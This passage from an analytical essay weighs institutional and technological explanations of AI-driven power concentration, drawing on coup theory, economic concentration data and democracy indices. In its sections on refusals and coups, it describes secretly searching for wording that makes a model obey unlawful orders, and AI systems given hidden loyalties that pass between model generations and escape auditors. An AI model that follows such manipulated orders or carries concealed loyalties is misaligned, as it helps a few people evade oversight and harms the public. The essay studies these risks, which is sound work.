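c is 5.5g when W is half of S and about 9.9g when W is 1% of S. If no challenger can offer more than $100, the leader can keep a supporter for about $18 a year in the first country and about $10 in the second. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) conclude in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* that a leader who cared only about staying in office would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, which in practice means rigged elections where everyone can vote.

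AI could reduce W, the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power, without any change to the constitution. A president would still need as many votes as before to win an election, but she might need far fewer people to help her ignore the result.

The theory supports only part of this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat W as a product of institutions such as electoral rules, so they give reasons to fear a small W but no evidence that AI will make W small. Their model also gives every supporter equal weight, which fits badly with a world in which one engineer might be able to switch off an army. The theory also suggests that generals and police chiefs have a selfish reason to oppose machines that could do their subordinates' jobs, because they belong to the winning coalition and do better when the leader can't easily replace them.

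### What a refusal is worth

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of all 20 officers in a chain of command, and each refuses independently with probability 10%. The probability that nobody refuses and the order succeeds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines do most of the work and the order needs only two officers, each as likely to refuse as before, the probability rises to 0.9², or 81%.

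This result depends on every officer being necessary. If any 15 of the 20 are enough, the order succeeds about 99% of the time. Real coups can succeed with few participants if everyone else stays out of the way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

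Human refusals also spread. An officer who hears that a colleague has refused learns that the order may fail, and becomes more likely to refuse as well. If a first refusal always led at least five more officers to refuse, the order that needs 15 of 20 would succeed only when nobody refused, and its chance of success would drop from 99% back to 12%. Refusals can matter even when they don't stop the order. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. His attorney general and deputy attorney general refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency.

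Copies of one AI model, given the same order in the same circumstances, will tend to comply together or refuse together. If the model refuses 10% of such orders, 20 copies will all obey about 90% of the time. Twenty human officers who each refuse 10% of the time, and decide independently, would all obey only about 12% of the time. But a shared response can also protect people. If developers train the model to refuse 95% of unlawful orders, a leader can't get round a refusal by looking for a more willing copy, as Nixon did when he went down the ranks of the Justice Department to find a willing official.

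A leader could search for wording that gets an AI model to follow an order it would otherwise refuse. People who hear a proposal for a coup may report it, so a plotter can safely approach only a few of them, whereas someone with a private copy of the model can test arguments on it in secret. If each argument has an independent 5% chance of working, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of finding one that does. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of search, in which a leader uses AI advisers to find legal arguments that human soldiers would not have taken seriously. So when AI carries out the orders, the check on a leader depends less on how many people are involved and more on who trains the model, who can experiment on it and who sees the records. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models refuse.

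### Coups with few human participants

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can also run robots. By their calculation, the largest AI company may have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computation as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. The range is wide because the comparison is very uncertain, but even one million copies would be a larger staff than almost any organisation has.

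Such systems could help somebody seize power if they were openly loyal to one person, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival state, and nobody need be planning a coup at the time. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict.

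A secret loyalty is harder to arrange and harder to notice. The head of an AI company could instruct the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until one designed or controlled military equipment. Outside auditors might miss it because the company's AI would be better than theirs. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult with existing systems, since models trained to deceive were easy to catch and the work would need many engineers, any of whom could reveal the plan. Creating a secret loyalty becomes feasible only once AI has taken over most of the engineers' work.

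Their remaining risk factor, exclusive access, is a danger even without disloyal machines in the army. A few executives or officials who alone had the best AI could use it to hack into military robots, or to design and build weapons in secret. Reasonable precautions contribute to the danger. A company that develops a model with advanced hacking skills has good reasons not to release it, but then only a few people can use it.

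Each of these factors makes the others more likely. For instance, an executive whose AI staff answer only to him can more easily build secret loyalties into AI systems used elsewhere. A president with better AI advice than anyone else can work out which AI systems would support her.

Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would attempt any of this. They believe countermeasures could "reduce the risk to very low levels" if work starts early enough. They want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and rules to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. In terms of the four-cell table, they expect strong institutions to keep the risk from advanced AI closer to 5 points than to 28. That puts them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than their scenarios suggest. The difference is that the institutions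 they have in mind mostly don't exist yet, and they think governments have to build them before the technology arrives.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them.

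If AI does more and more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers lose the wages that made them valuable customers, and strikes lose their force. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies need their citizens less, while AI surveillance makes protest easier to prevent. Competition keeps the process going, because a firm that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that insists on it may fear losing a war. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

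Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would only shift the problem to the state. Citizens who once had leverage over the state as taxpayers would depend on its goodwill for their living, just as its reasons for goodwill were disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about culture, where a government that regulates AI propaganda to protect its citizens gains more control over what they hear.

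The argument is persuasive about incentives but probably overstates how much they affect who holds power. Retired people in many democracies live largely on state pensions and produce little, yet they have great political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working relatives and neighbours whom the state still needs, and that there is no example yet of a country without such workers.

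The theory is also hard to test early. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. A decade of rising wages would therefore fit their theory and the view that nothing is wrong equally well. They propose other measures that could distinguish the two views earlier, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

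*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The criticism is reasonable, because AI development depends on chip factories, power grids and investors who expect customers, and a society in which most people were losing their incomes might not sustain all of these. Such an interruption would itself be a disaster for many people, though perhaps a temporary one.

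In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to the people who own or govern AI, which they compare to oil. A government that gets its money from oil can neglect its people because it doesn't need them to be productive, and Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that get their money from AI to be tempted to do the same. They think AI would be worse because oil states still need some workers to pump and ship the oil. Oil states also know the oil may run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries.

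Drago said on the podcast Limitless that the curse is a set of incentives and doesn't guarantee that governments will stop caring about ordinary people. Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the oil version. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it put the money into a fund for the public. Statistical studies of oil states are needed to judge whether Norway is typical, but the example shows that institutions can override the incentive, at least in a country that still needs workers for other things. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue to see whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a steep rise that came mostly from AI companies would be a warning.

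### A company ahead of its government

Kulveit, Drago and their co-authors describe changes that could take decades, while Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) describes one that could take months. She begins by arguing that software developers already need AI to find security flaws before attackers with AI do, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Auditors, police and armies may eventually all need AI to protect people from other people's AI.

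This would be less worrying if many companies could supply it. Cotra says the leading companies have been within a few months of each other, but that a lead of this length could come to matter much more. Suppose one company is three months ahead and capability, on some scale, doubles every year. Its systems are then about 19% more capable than its rival's. If AI takes over AI research and capability begins to double every month, the same three-month lead makes its systems eight times as capable. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation of AI research would produce about three years' worth of progress at recent rates.

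At that point the government might have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect itself from that same AI. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, it would be as though double agents ran the government. The company might also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

The story about dependence seems more plausible than the one about weapons, because it requires only that officials keep buying the best product on the market. To make weapons, a company needs factories, materials and time, and until the weapons are ready, a government with loyal soldiers can arrest the executives and cut off the electricity.

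Cotra doubts that governments can solve the problem by keeping several companies equally advanced, because this would be difficult to arrange and a close race leaves less time to make AI systems safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to check that companies follow both rules. A reader commenting as Linch thinks governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. That would remove the danger of a company overpowering the state, but it would give the same systems to the head of government. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

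### Technologies that too many people can use

Ordinary government can also fail when a technology spreads power too widely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

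To illustrate this, Bostrom imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his scenario, governments could try to ban physics research or confiscate glass and batteries, but the method would become known, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city. He argues that we avoided that world through luck, since nobody knew beforehand that bombs would be hard to make.

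Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary enough that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

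Needing many people's cooperation is a safeguard in the officers' case, but when each person can act alone, the danger grows with the number of people who are able to act. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. The chance that at least one person would use it is about 0.001% if ten people can build it, and over 99.99% if ten million can.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis isn't specifically about AI, which matters mainly as a possible source of black balls, for example by helping amateurs make pathogens. He also accepts that a vulnerability can close if somebody invents an affordable defence, so Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience depends on defences arriving in time.

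Bostrom defines a vulnerable world partly by what governments can't do, so supporters of the institutional view could say that it is simply a world with bad institutions. But the general remedy he considers is constant surveillance of everyone, with much stronger global government. It would be odd to call the absence of these measures an institutional failure, since most people would think having them was worse. Such measures would also give a few officials the kind of control that Davidson and colleagues are trying to prevent. For biology, Bostrom suggests milder steps, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, which resemble the screening that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

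### Whether rivals and open models would restore the balance

One objection to this argument is that everyone will have AI. If a company builds an AI workforce, so will its competitors, the government and foreign states, and they will keep each other in check as they do now.

This objection is strongest against Cotra, whose argument depends on one company getting far ahead. It is weaker against the others. If ten governments have equally good robot armies, they may deter one another from invading, but their citizens still face rulers who no longer need their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between states makes matters worse, because it pushes each government to automate faster. Within a country, a balance between companies doesn't stop a president from buying from all of them and demanding the same obedience from each product.

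Another objection is that open models, which anyone can download and run, will spread the capability to ordinary people. Some trends support this. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three. If the price of computing stayed the same, matching a frontier model that cost $1 billion to train this year would cost about $111 million in two years. By then, a new frontier model would cost about $6.3 billion. Capability therefore spreads quickly, but it reaches most people after the leading developers have built something better. How much this delay matters depends on how much can happen during it, and so on how fast AI research will accelerate.

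Open models also don't give everyone equal access to hardware. A citizen with the same model as her government might run one copy while the government runs a million. Where wide access does spread a dangerous capability, it reduces the concentration of power but increases the risk of the misuse that worries Bostrom. Society might still accept that exchange of risks, especially if defences are good, but open models aren't a complete answer for someone who worries about both.

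### Permission, and whether anyone can withdraw it

The deepest objection is that almost every route requires an institution to allow it. Armies get robot soldiers only if somebody signs the contract. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a president replaces civil servants with AI that puts his orders first, and judges let him do it. Governments can tax AI companies and keep heeding voters, as Norway did when it taxed oil companies. Even an AI with a secret loyalty gets into the army only if officials earlier failed to require proper audits. If each step needs a bad decision by a court, ministry or legislature, perhaps the risk comes from those decisions.

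The objection is right that institutions are a component cause, but that doesn't make them the main cause, just as the switch isn't the sole cause of the light in Rothman and Greenland's example. An army could have signed foolish contracts in 1990, but no supplier could have sold it soldiers that never refuse orders. Much of the permission that institutions give is also hard to recognise at the time. A ministry that automates its payroll office, then its benefits office, then its police dispatch may never make a decision that anyone would describe as giving up a check on power.

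The main reply from the technology view is that this permission may be irreversible. When a democracy makes an ordinary mistake, voters can replace the government, courts can overturn the decision, and officials and police will carry out the correction. Once AI systems have replaced the officials and police, a court that revokes the permission has to rely on those systems to enforce its ruling. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible", and Drago and Laine warn in the *Intelligence Curse* series that today's power structures may become "permanent and frozen". Davidson and colleagues add that the winners of a coup could use AI to preserve their goals far into the future.

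Irreversibility changes how well institutions have to perform. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government grants a dangerous permission. If it takes five years to notice and undo the mistake, the country spends about 5% of its time in danger over the long run. If no one can undo it, the chance that the country is stuck with the mistake is about 40% after 50 years and 63% after 100. The same institution, with the same error rate, is tolerable in one case and disastrous in the other. (All these figures are invented.)

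But it's hard to show that such an arrangement would be permanent. Robot armies need spare parts, electricity and software repairs, and people would supply them for some time. Rulers die, allies quarrel, and AI systems may not stay as loyal as their owners expect. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if the plotters control only one country, other countries could prevent a permanent lock-in. No society has ever run without needing most of its people, so there is no direct historical evidence of how long such a regime would last.

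If the reply is correct, a mainly institutional error could still be a new kind of problem. There would also be more reason to follow Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that can be corrected later, and good institutions would matter most before they grant these permissions.

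## Measurements of concentration and oversight before and after 2022

The institutional view holds that private power was already concentrated, and oversight already weak, before advanced AI arrived. Measurements that span many years can test this claim. The natural dividing line is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the general public began to use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. If concentration rose and oversight weakened well before then, AI can't have started either trend, though it could have accelerated them. Only data from the years since can show whether it did.

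### Large firms' share of the economy

The longest American series on corporate concentration comes from tax returns. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised tables that the Internal Revenue Service has published since 1918. The tables sort corporations into size bands without naming them, and give the number in each band along with their total assets, sales or profits. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann fitted a curve across the bands to estimate how much belonged to the largest 1%. Adding up the top bands gave almost the same answer.

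The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018, while the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Sales also became more concentrated, with the top 1%'s share rising from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Manufacturing and mining contributed more to the rise before the 1970s, and services and retail contributed more afterwards. In retail and wholesale trade, the top 1% held an average of 49% of assets in the 1930s, 54% in the 1970s and 86% in the 2010s.

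By this measure, the trend began several generations before generative AI. But it is only a rough measure of power. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so even the top 0.1% contained some 5,800 firms, far too many to act as a small group. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends. They also found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, and they make no claim about market power, because concentration can accompany either more or less competition.

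It is also unclear whether institutions caused the trend. Economists have studied several possible explanations, including lax competition policy, new technology and economies of scale. If expensive machines and software favour large firms, technology caused part of the old trend that institutionalists cite.

### Whether market power rose

Economists usually measure market power by the markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit (its marginal cost). De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average American markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Companies don't publish their marginal costs, so the three economists inferred them from the accounts of publicly traded firms, using the formula

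markup = θ × (sales ÷ cost of goods sold).

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of the inputs it can easily vary. Suppose θ is 0.85 and a firm's goods cost it $70 and sell for $100. Its markup is 0.85 × 100/70, or about 1.21. If the cost falls to $53 and sales stay the same, the markup rises to about 1.60. The median markup did not change between 1980 and 2016. The average rose because the highest markups rose sharply and sales shifted towards firms that already had high markups.

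This result is now in serious doubt. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original code dropped every observation that lacked figures for capital or for overheads such as selling and administration. This removed 27% of the data, including observations from companies as large as Ford and Citigroup, and the article didn't mention it. When they restored these observations and excluded finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

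They exclude finance because the database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as a cost. The formula therefore gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 2,130% in 2016. In reply, De Loecker and colleagues blamed the different result on a few unusual drug companies in the restored data. Benkard and colleagues then dropped the whole drug industry and got much the same result.

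Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu seem to be right, at least about what the published method yields. But in their version, sales still move towards high-markup firms, and the highest markups still rise, by about half as much. Within individual firms, the average markup fell. This looks more like successful firms growing than like regulators allowing everyone to raise prices.

Studies using other methods give mixed evidence. *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) uses detailed prices and quantities in more than 100 categories of consumer products to estimate that markups rose by about 30% between 2006 and 2019. It attributes the rise mainly to falling costs, since real prices rose only slightly. Baker and Scott Morton, specialists in competition policy, maintain that American market power has grown for decades, citing similar findings from studies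 with different weaknesses. There is fairly good evidence that some firms pulled ahead, but much weaker evidence that competition declined throughout the economy.

Measured concentration also depends on the geographic area chosen. The standard index, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent shop, the index is 1 in every town and 0.1 nationally. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade, the index falls to 0.5 in each town, because shoppers now have a choice, but rises to 0.275 nationally.

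Between 1990 and 2014, national concentration rose in most US industries, but local concentration fell in industries that accounted for 78% of employment and 72% of sales, according to *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021). The data came from a commercial database of the sales, staff and location of individual business sites. When Walmart opened a store, the concentration index for its industry in that ZIP code fell by 0.15, and the area still had more competing shops seven years later.

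The local figure matters more for shoppers. It is less relevant to political influence, because a company with branches in fifty states lobbies the same Congress as everyone else. Frontier models don't have local markets either, since customers in Ohio and Texas choose among the same few suppliers. The finding therefore weakens the case that ordinary consumers lost out to large firms before 2022 more than it weakens the case that those firms gained political influence.

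### Congress and the agencies

No single measure of oversight covers as many years as the tax series, but some changes are easy to date. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give its members technical advice that didn't come from companies or the president. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing, and by the end cost about $22 million a year. The Republican majority elected in 1994 had promised a smaller government, and in 1995, 27 years before ChatGPT's release, Congress stopped funding the office, which had been its main source of independent technical advice.

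The same majority cut the staff of House committees, who do much of the work of investigating agencies and companies, by more than a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, shrank from nearly 5,000 employees in 1993 to about 3,000 in 2015. Meanwhile, federal spending more than doubled after inflation between 1990 and 2024, and the executive branch employed about 2.3 million civilians outside the Post Office in both years.

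Comparing staff numbers with spending exaggerates the decline, because much of the new money went to pensions, health insurance and interest, which need few officials per dollar. Contractors also did a growing share of the government's work, so judging by staff numbers alone overstates the loss of capacity. However, Schaake criticizes this dependence on private firms in *The Tech Coup*.

Some oversight bodies gained staff, funding or powers. The Food and Drug Administration roughly doubled its staff between 2000 and 2023, partly with fees from the drug industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets, also expanded. In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with funding that didn't depend on annual budget votes. The Government Accountability Office opened a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the work of the old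 Office of Technology Assessment. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act of 2022 allowed the European Commission to fine the largest online platforms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

These cases don't show a general decline, but losses were greater at the agencies that deal with technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law against them, had about 1,700 staff in the late 1970s and about 1,100 in 2021, although the economy had grown much larger.

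In 2024, after generative AI had begun to spread, the Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision. The case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, was about who should pay for observers on fishing boats. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they can give weight to the agency's expertise, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress can't foresee future questions.

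The ruling makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old statute to a new technology, because a company that sues has a better chance of winning. It also gives courts more power over agencies, which someone who mainly fears an overbearing executive could count as stronger oversight. Conservative lawyers had campaigned against *Chevron* for many years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

In 2025, the Trump administration cut the federal civilian workforce by about a tenth through dismissals, incentives to resign and a freeze on most hiring. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and local governments from hackers, lost about a third of its staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops tests and standards for AI, also lost staff. The administration closed 18F, a team of software specialists who helped other agencies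 build and buy technology. The main motives were political and budgetary, but some of the officials involved wanted AI to take over employees' work, so the technology may already have made such cuts easier to justify.

### Scores for democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country on hundreds of questions and combines some of the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. The index covers elections, free expression, civil liberties and the ability of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. The project's latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 in 2005.

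The size of the global decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, back to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level. Weighted by GDP, it peaked in 2000 and has fallen by 36%. All three declines began at least a decade before ChatGPT was released.

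The American score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term, recovered to 0.79 by 2023, and dropped to 0.57 in 2025. According to Nord and colleagues, that was the largest one-year fall in a series that begins in 1789. The component for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Experts reassess the election items only in election years, so those items in the 2025 score still reflect their judgment of the 2024 vote.

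All this depends on the experts' standards staying the same. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng note that V-Dem's statistical model allows for some experts being harsher than others, but assumes that each expert's harshness stays constant over time. If experts everywhere read alarming news about Hungary and begin to rate other countries lower, average scores can fall even though little has changed in those countries.

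Little and Meng therefore looked for indicators that need little judgment, with data up to about 2021. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Leaders weren't evading term limits more often, and constitutional limits on executive power were steady or slightly stronger. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had been killed. Little and Meng concluded that existing evidence didn't justify claims of a major global decline, though they allowed that leaders might be using subtler methods that these indicators miss. In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they wrote that all sides agree that democracy is weakening in at least some countries.

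Their challenge is a good reason to distrust exact statements such as "back to 1978". It matters less for claims about oversight, because most of their indicators concern elections, and those on executive power mostly record formal rules. The text of the American constitution didn't change in 2025, so a count of formal rules would have shown no decline in oversight that year even if Congress had stopped restraining the president altogether. Legislative oversight is hard to measure without asking for opinions, and opinions about American politics were unusually heated in 2025. The measured direction of the American change is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

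### What the dates can settle

The institutional view is largely right on the narrow question of which came first. Large firms' share of the economy was rising in the 1930s, Congress cut its technical advice in 1995, and V-Dem's main global averages of democracy peaked between 2000 and 2012. AI caused none of these changes. The growth of some regulators and the doubts about markups make the record less uniform than critics of corporate power often suggest, but they don't change the order of events.

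The fact that the older trends came first doesn't show that they would cause the new danger. The two views disagree about whether institutions at full strength could contain that danger, and the order of events can't settle this. The data series also measure only firms and institutions, not how much harm resulted.

Concentration, weak oversight and AI could also share a common cause. Cheap computing, which made modern AI possible, may have helped large firms grow and, through social media, made governing harder. The three would then be correlated over the long run even if none of them caused the others.

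### Whether the trends changed after 2022

Most of the long data series end before 2022, so they can't show whether AI has affected concentration or oversight since then. The tax data end in 2018, the disputed markup estimates in 2016, and Little and Meng's indicators around 2021. V-Dem's scores run to 2025, and the American score falls steeply at the end, but V-Dem's report attributes the fall to the actions of a president and his party. The best place to look for an effect of AI is the AI industry itself.

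Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are the largest investors in data centres. According to their annual accounts, their combined capital spending was about $23 billion in 2015, $70 billion in 2019 and $150 billion in 2022. It hardly changed in 2023, then reached about $400 billion in 2025. The companies' plans for 2026 implied a further rise of more than 50%.

The break after 2022 looks smaller in growth rates than in dollar amounts. Spending grew by about 30% a year between 2015 and 2022, and about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. But the earlier figures include the many warehouses that Amazon built during the pandemic, while most of the recent increase went on chips and data centres. From 2023, when the companies began to respond to ChatGPT, spending grew by over 60% a year. AI has probably accelerated an existing trend, and by enough that very few other companies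 can keep up.

This spending also connects the two suspected causes. The four companies could afford it because they already dominated search, online shopping, social media or cloud computing, so older concentration influenced who would build AI. But two newer companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop some of the best models and have overtaken much larger firms, although they rely on large firms for computers and investment.

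The supply of chips is more concentrated than any other part of the industry. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train and run large models, and analysts' estimates of its share in 2024 ranged from about 70% to 95%. It was already the leading supplier before 2022, so its share has changed less than the importance of the market. Its sales to data centres rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Governments now worry about Nvidia's dominance, which few people outside the industry had reason to notice before. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, increased its share of the world's contract chipmaking from a little under 60% in late 2022 to about 70% in mid-2025.

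Cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet, followed a different course. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of the world market in late 2021, 66% a year later and about 63% in mid-2025. Their combined share was growing before generative AI spread and stopped growing afterwards, partly because newer companies began renting out AI chips. The market grew by about three quarters over those years, so the three companies still earned far more.

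Market shares are also a poor test of the technology view's main prediction, which is about how many people a ruler or owner needs. A cloud company could keep the same market share while AI took over the work of half its staff.

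## Statistical studies of how technologies changed political power

Economists and political scientists have used historical changes to estimate how technologies affect political power. For example, armies grew enormously after railways arrived and shrank again in the late twentieth century. Army size is a more direct sign of how many people a ruler needs than any company's market share. Researchers can't run experiments on whole countries, so the reliability of each study depends on the comparison it uses.

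### Railways and mass armies

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage compiled figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (working paper 2012, journal version 2014). They attribute the growth of armies mainly to better food supply. Before the railway, armies lived largely off the farmland they marched through, so an army of a million men would soon have starved. Trains could bring food, ammunition and fresh troops from far away. In the late twentieth century, missiles and guided bombs allowed governments to destroy distant targets with far fewer soldiers.

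Great powers at war had about 95,000 troops on average in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. To test whether technology explains the growth, Onorato and colleagues compared each country only with itself in other years (country fixed effects), so that permanent differences between countries, such as Britain being an island, can't produce the result. Wartime armies were no larger after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with making mass armies possible. They were about two million men larger after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, and about 1.2 million smaller after 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available.

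Many other things changed around those dates, so Onorato and colleagues measured the length of railway track directly. Among the great powers, each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more wartime troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the figure was only 7,000 to 11,000, so the estimate for great powers probably doesn't apply everywhere.

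Onorato and colleagues consider whether governments built railways because they wanted large armies. They cite research showing that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. They also compare the British army with the British navy, since trains do little to help a navy grow. Between 1813 and 1917, the number of soldiers rose by 1,231%, while the number of sailors rose by a little over 150%.

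There is fairly strong evidence that railways enlarged armies. The evidence that missiles shrank them is weak, because few great-power wars have taken place since 1970 and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars.

### Whether soldiers gained political rights

Onorato and colleagues counted soldiers, but a large army doesn't necessarily give its soldiers power. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) offers a theory of how it might, which assumes that conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain. A small ruling group that needs a mass army may therefore choose to share power. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested a related idea in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), using worldwide data since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made a country more likely to give more men the vote, but only in wartime.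 That fits the idea that people can bargain with a ruler while the ruler urgently needs them.

A fall in the need for soldiers was not enough by itself to undo established democracy in Britain or the United States, even if that need had earlier helped people win rights. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from former conscripts. Perhaps both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, or perhaps elections and courts could by then protect the vote on their own.

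Broadstreet's *The Perils of Modern Arms* describes a study of countries from 1850 to 2010. Outside Western Europe, modern weapons often arrived before a large middle class did, and governments that could easily overpower their own people were less democratic and used violent repression more often. Modern arms also reduced governments' need to offer political concessions in return for taxes and military service. These governments may have bought more weapons because they were already repressive, so the weapons may not explain the whole difference. But the contrast with Western Europe suggests that arms technology does more political damage where representative institutions are not yet established.

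### Oil and autocracy

Oil is a resource, not a technology, but it lets researchers study what happens when a government can pay its bills without its people's work, which is the worry behind the intelligence curse. In an influential 2001 article, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. According to Andersen and Ross, many later studies found that authoritarian countries with more oil wealth are less likely to become democracies.

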